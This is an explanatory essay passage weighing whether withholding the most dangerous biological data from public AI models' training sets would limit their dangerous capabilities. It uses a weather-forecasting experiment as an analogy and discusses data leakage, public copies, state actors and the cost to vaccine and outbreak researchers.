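If models can predict well only where they have relevant records, withholding the most dangerous records should limit the models' dangerous capabilities. Some biosecurity researchers propose keeping most biological data open while restricting the small part that would most help someone make a pathogen more harmful. Approved scientists could still use the restricted data, but developers would leave it out of the training data for public models.

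In Sun and colleagues' weather experiment, leaving strong cyclones out of a model's training data spoiled its forecasts of the most violent storms but hardly affected the rest. Restricting a small part of the biological data might similarly remove a dangerous ability without much effect on the model's other abilities. Data from interventions are probably the most important to restrict, since they improved predictions about genetic changes far more than observations of unaltered cells did.

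The same experiment also shows how restricting data could fail, because data on strong storms in other ocean basins partly made up for the missing data. Data on harmless organisms might likewise reveal something about dangerous ones. Filters can also miss some of the data they are meant to remove, which is how the 1930 language model learned about later events.

Another objection is that much of the sensitive data is already public and nobody can recall the copies, so restrictions would work better for future measurements than for old ones. They would also do little to stop a government that can run its own experiments, although it would have to spend the time and money. And if Nielsen is right that dangers are hidden in general scientific knowledge, no list of sensitive records would be complete.

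Restricting access to records most seriously harms people who work on defenses, because those who design vaccines or watch for new outbreaks may need the same data that would help an attacker. A slow approval process could delay them, and small laboratories or those in poorer countries might never get access. It is also hard to decide in advance which records are dangerous, and a published list could point attackers toward them.

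These objections favor narrow rules that cover mainly new data and give legitimate researchers quick access. How much such rules achieve depends on how much AI can do without new experiments. If AI still needs many experiments, withholding old results forces an attacker to repeat slow and conspicuous work. If it needs only a few, the restrictions delay an attacker less, and controls on supplies, equipment and laboratories have to provide more of the protection.
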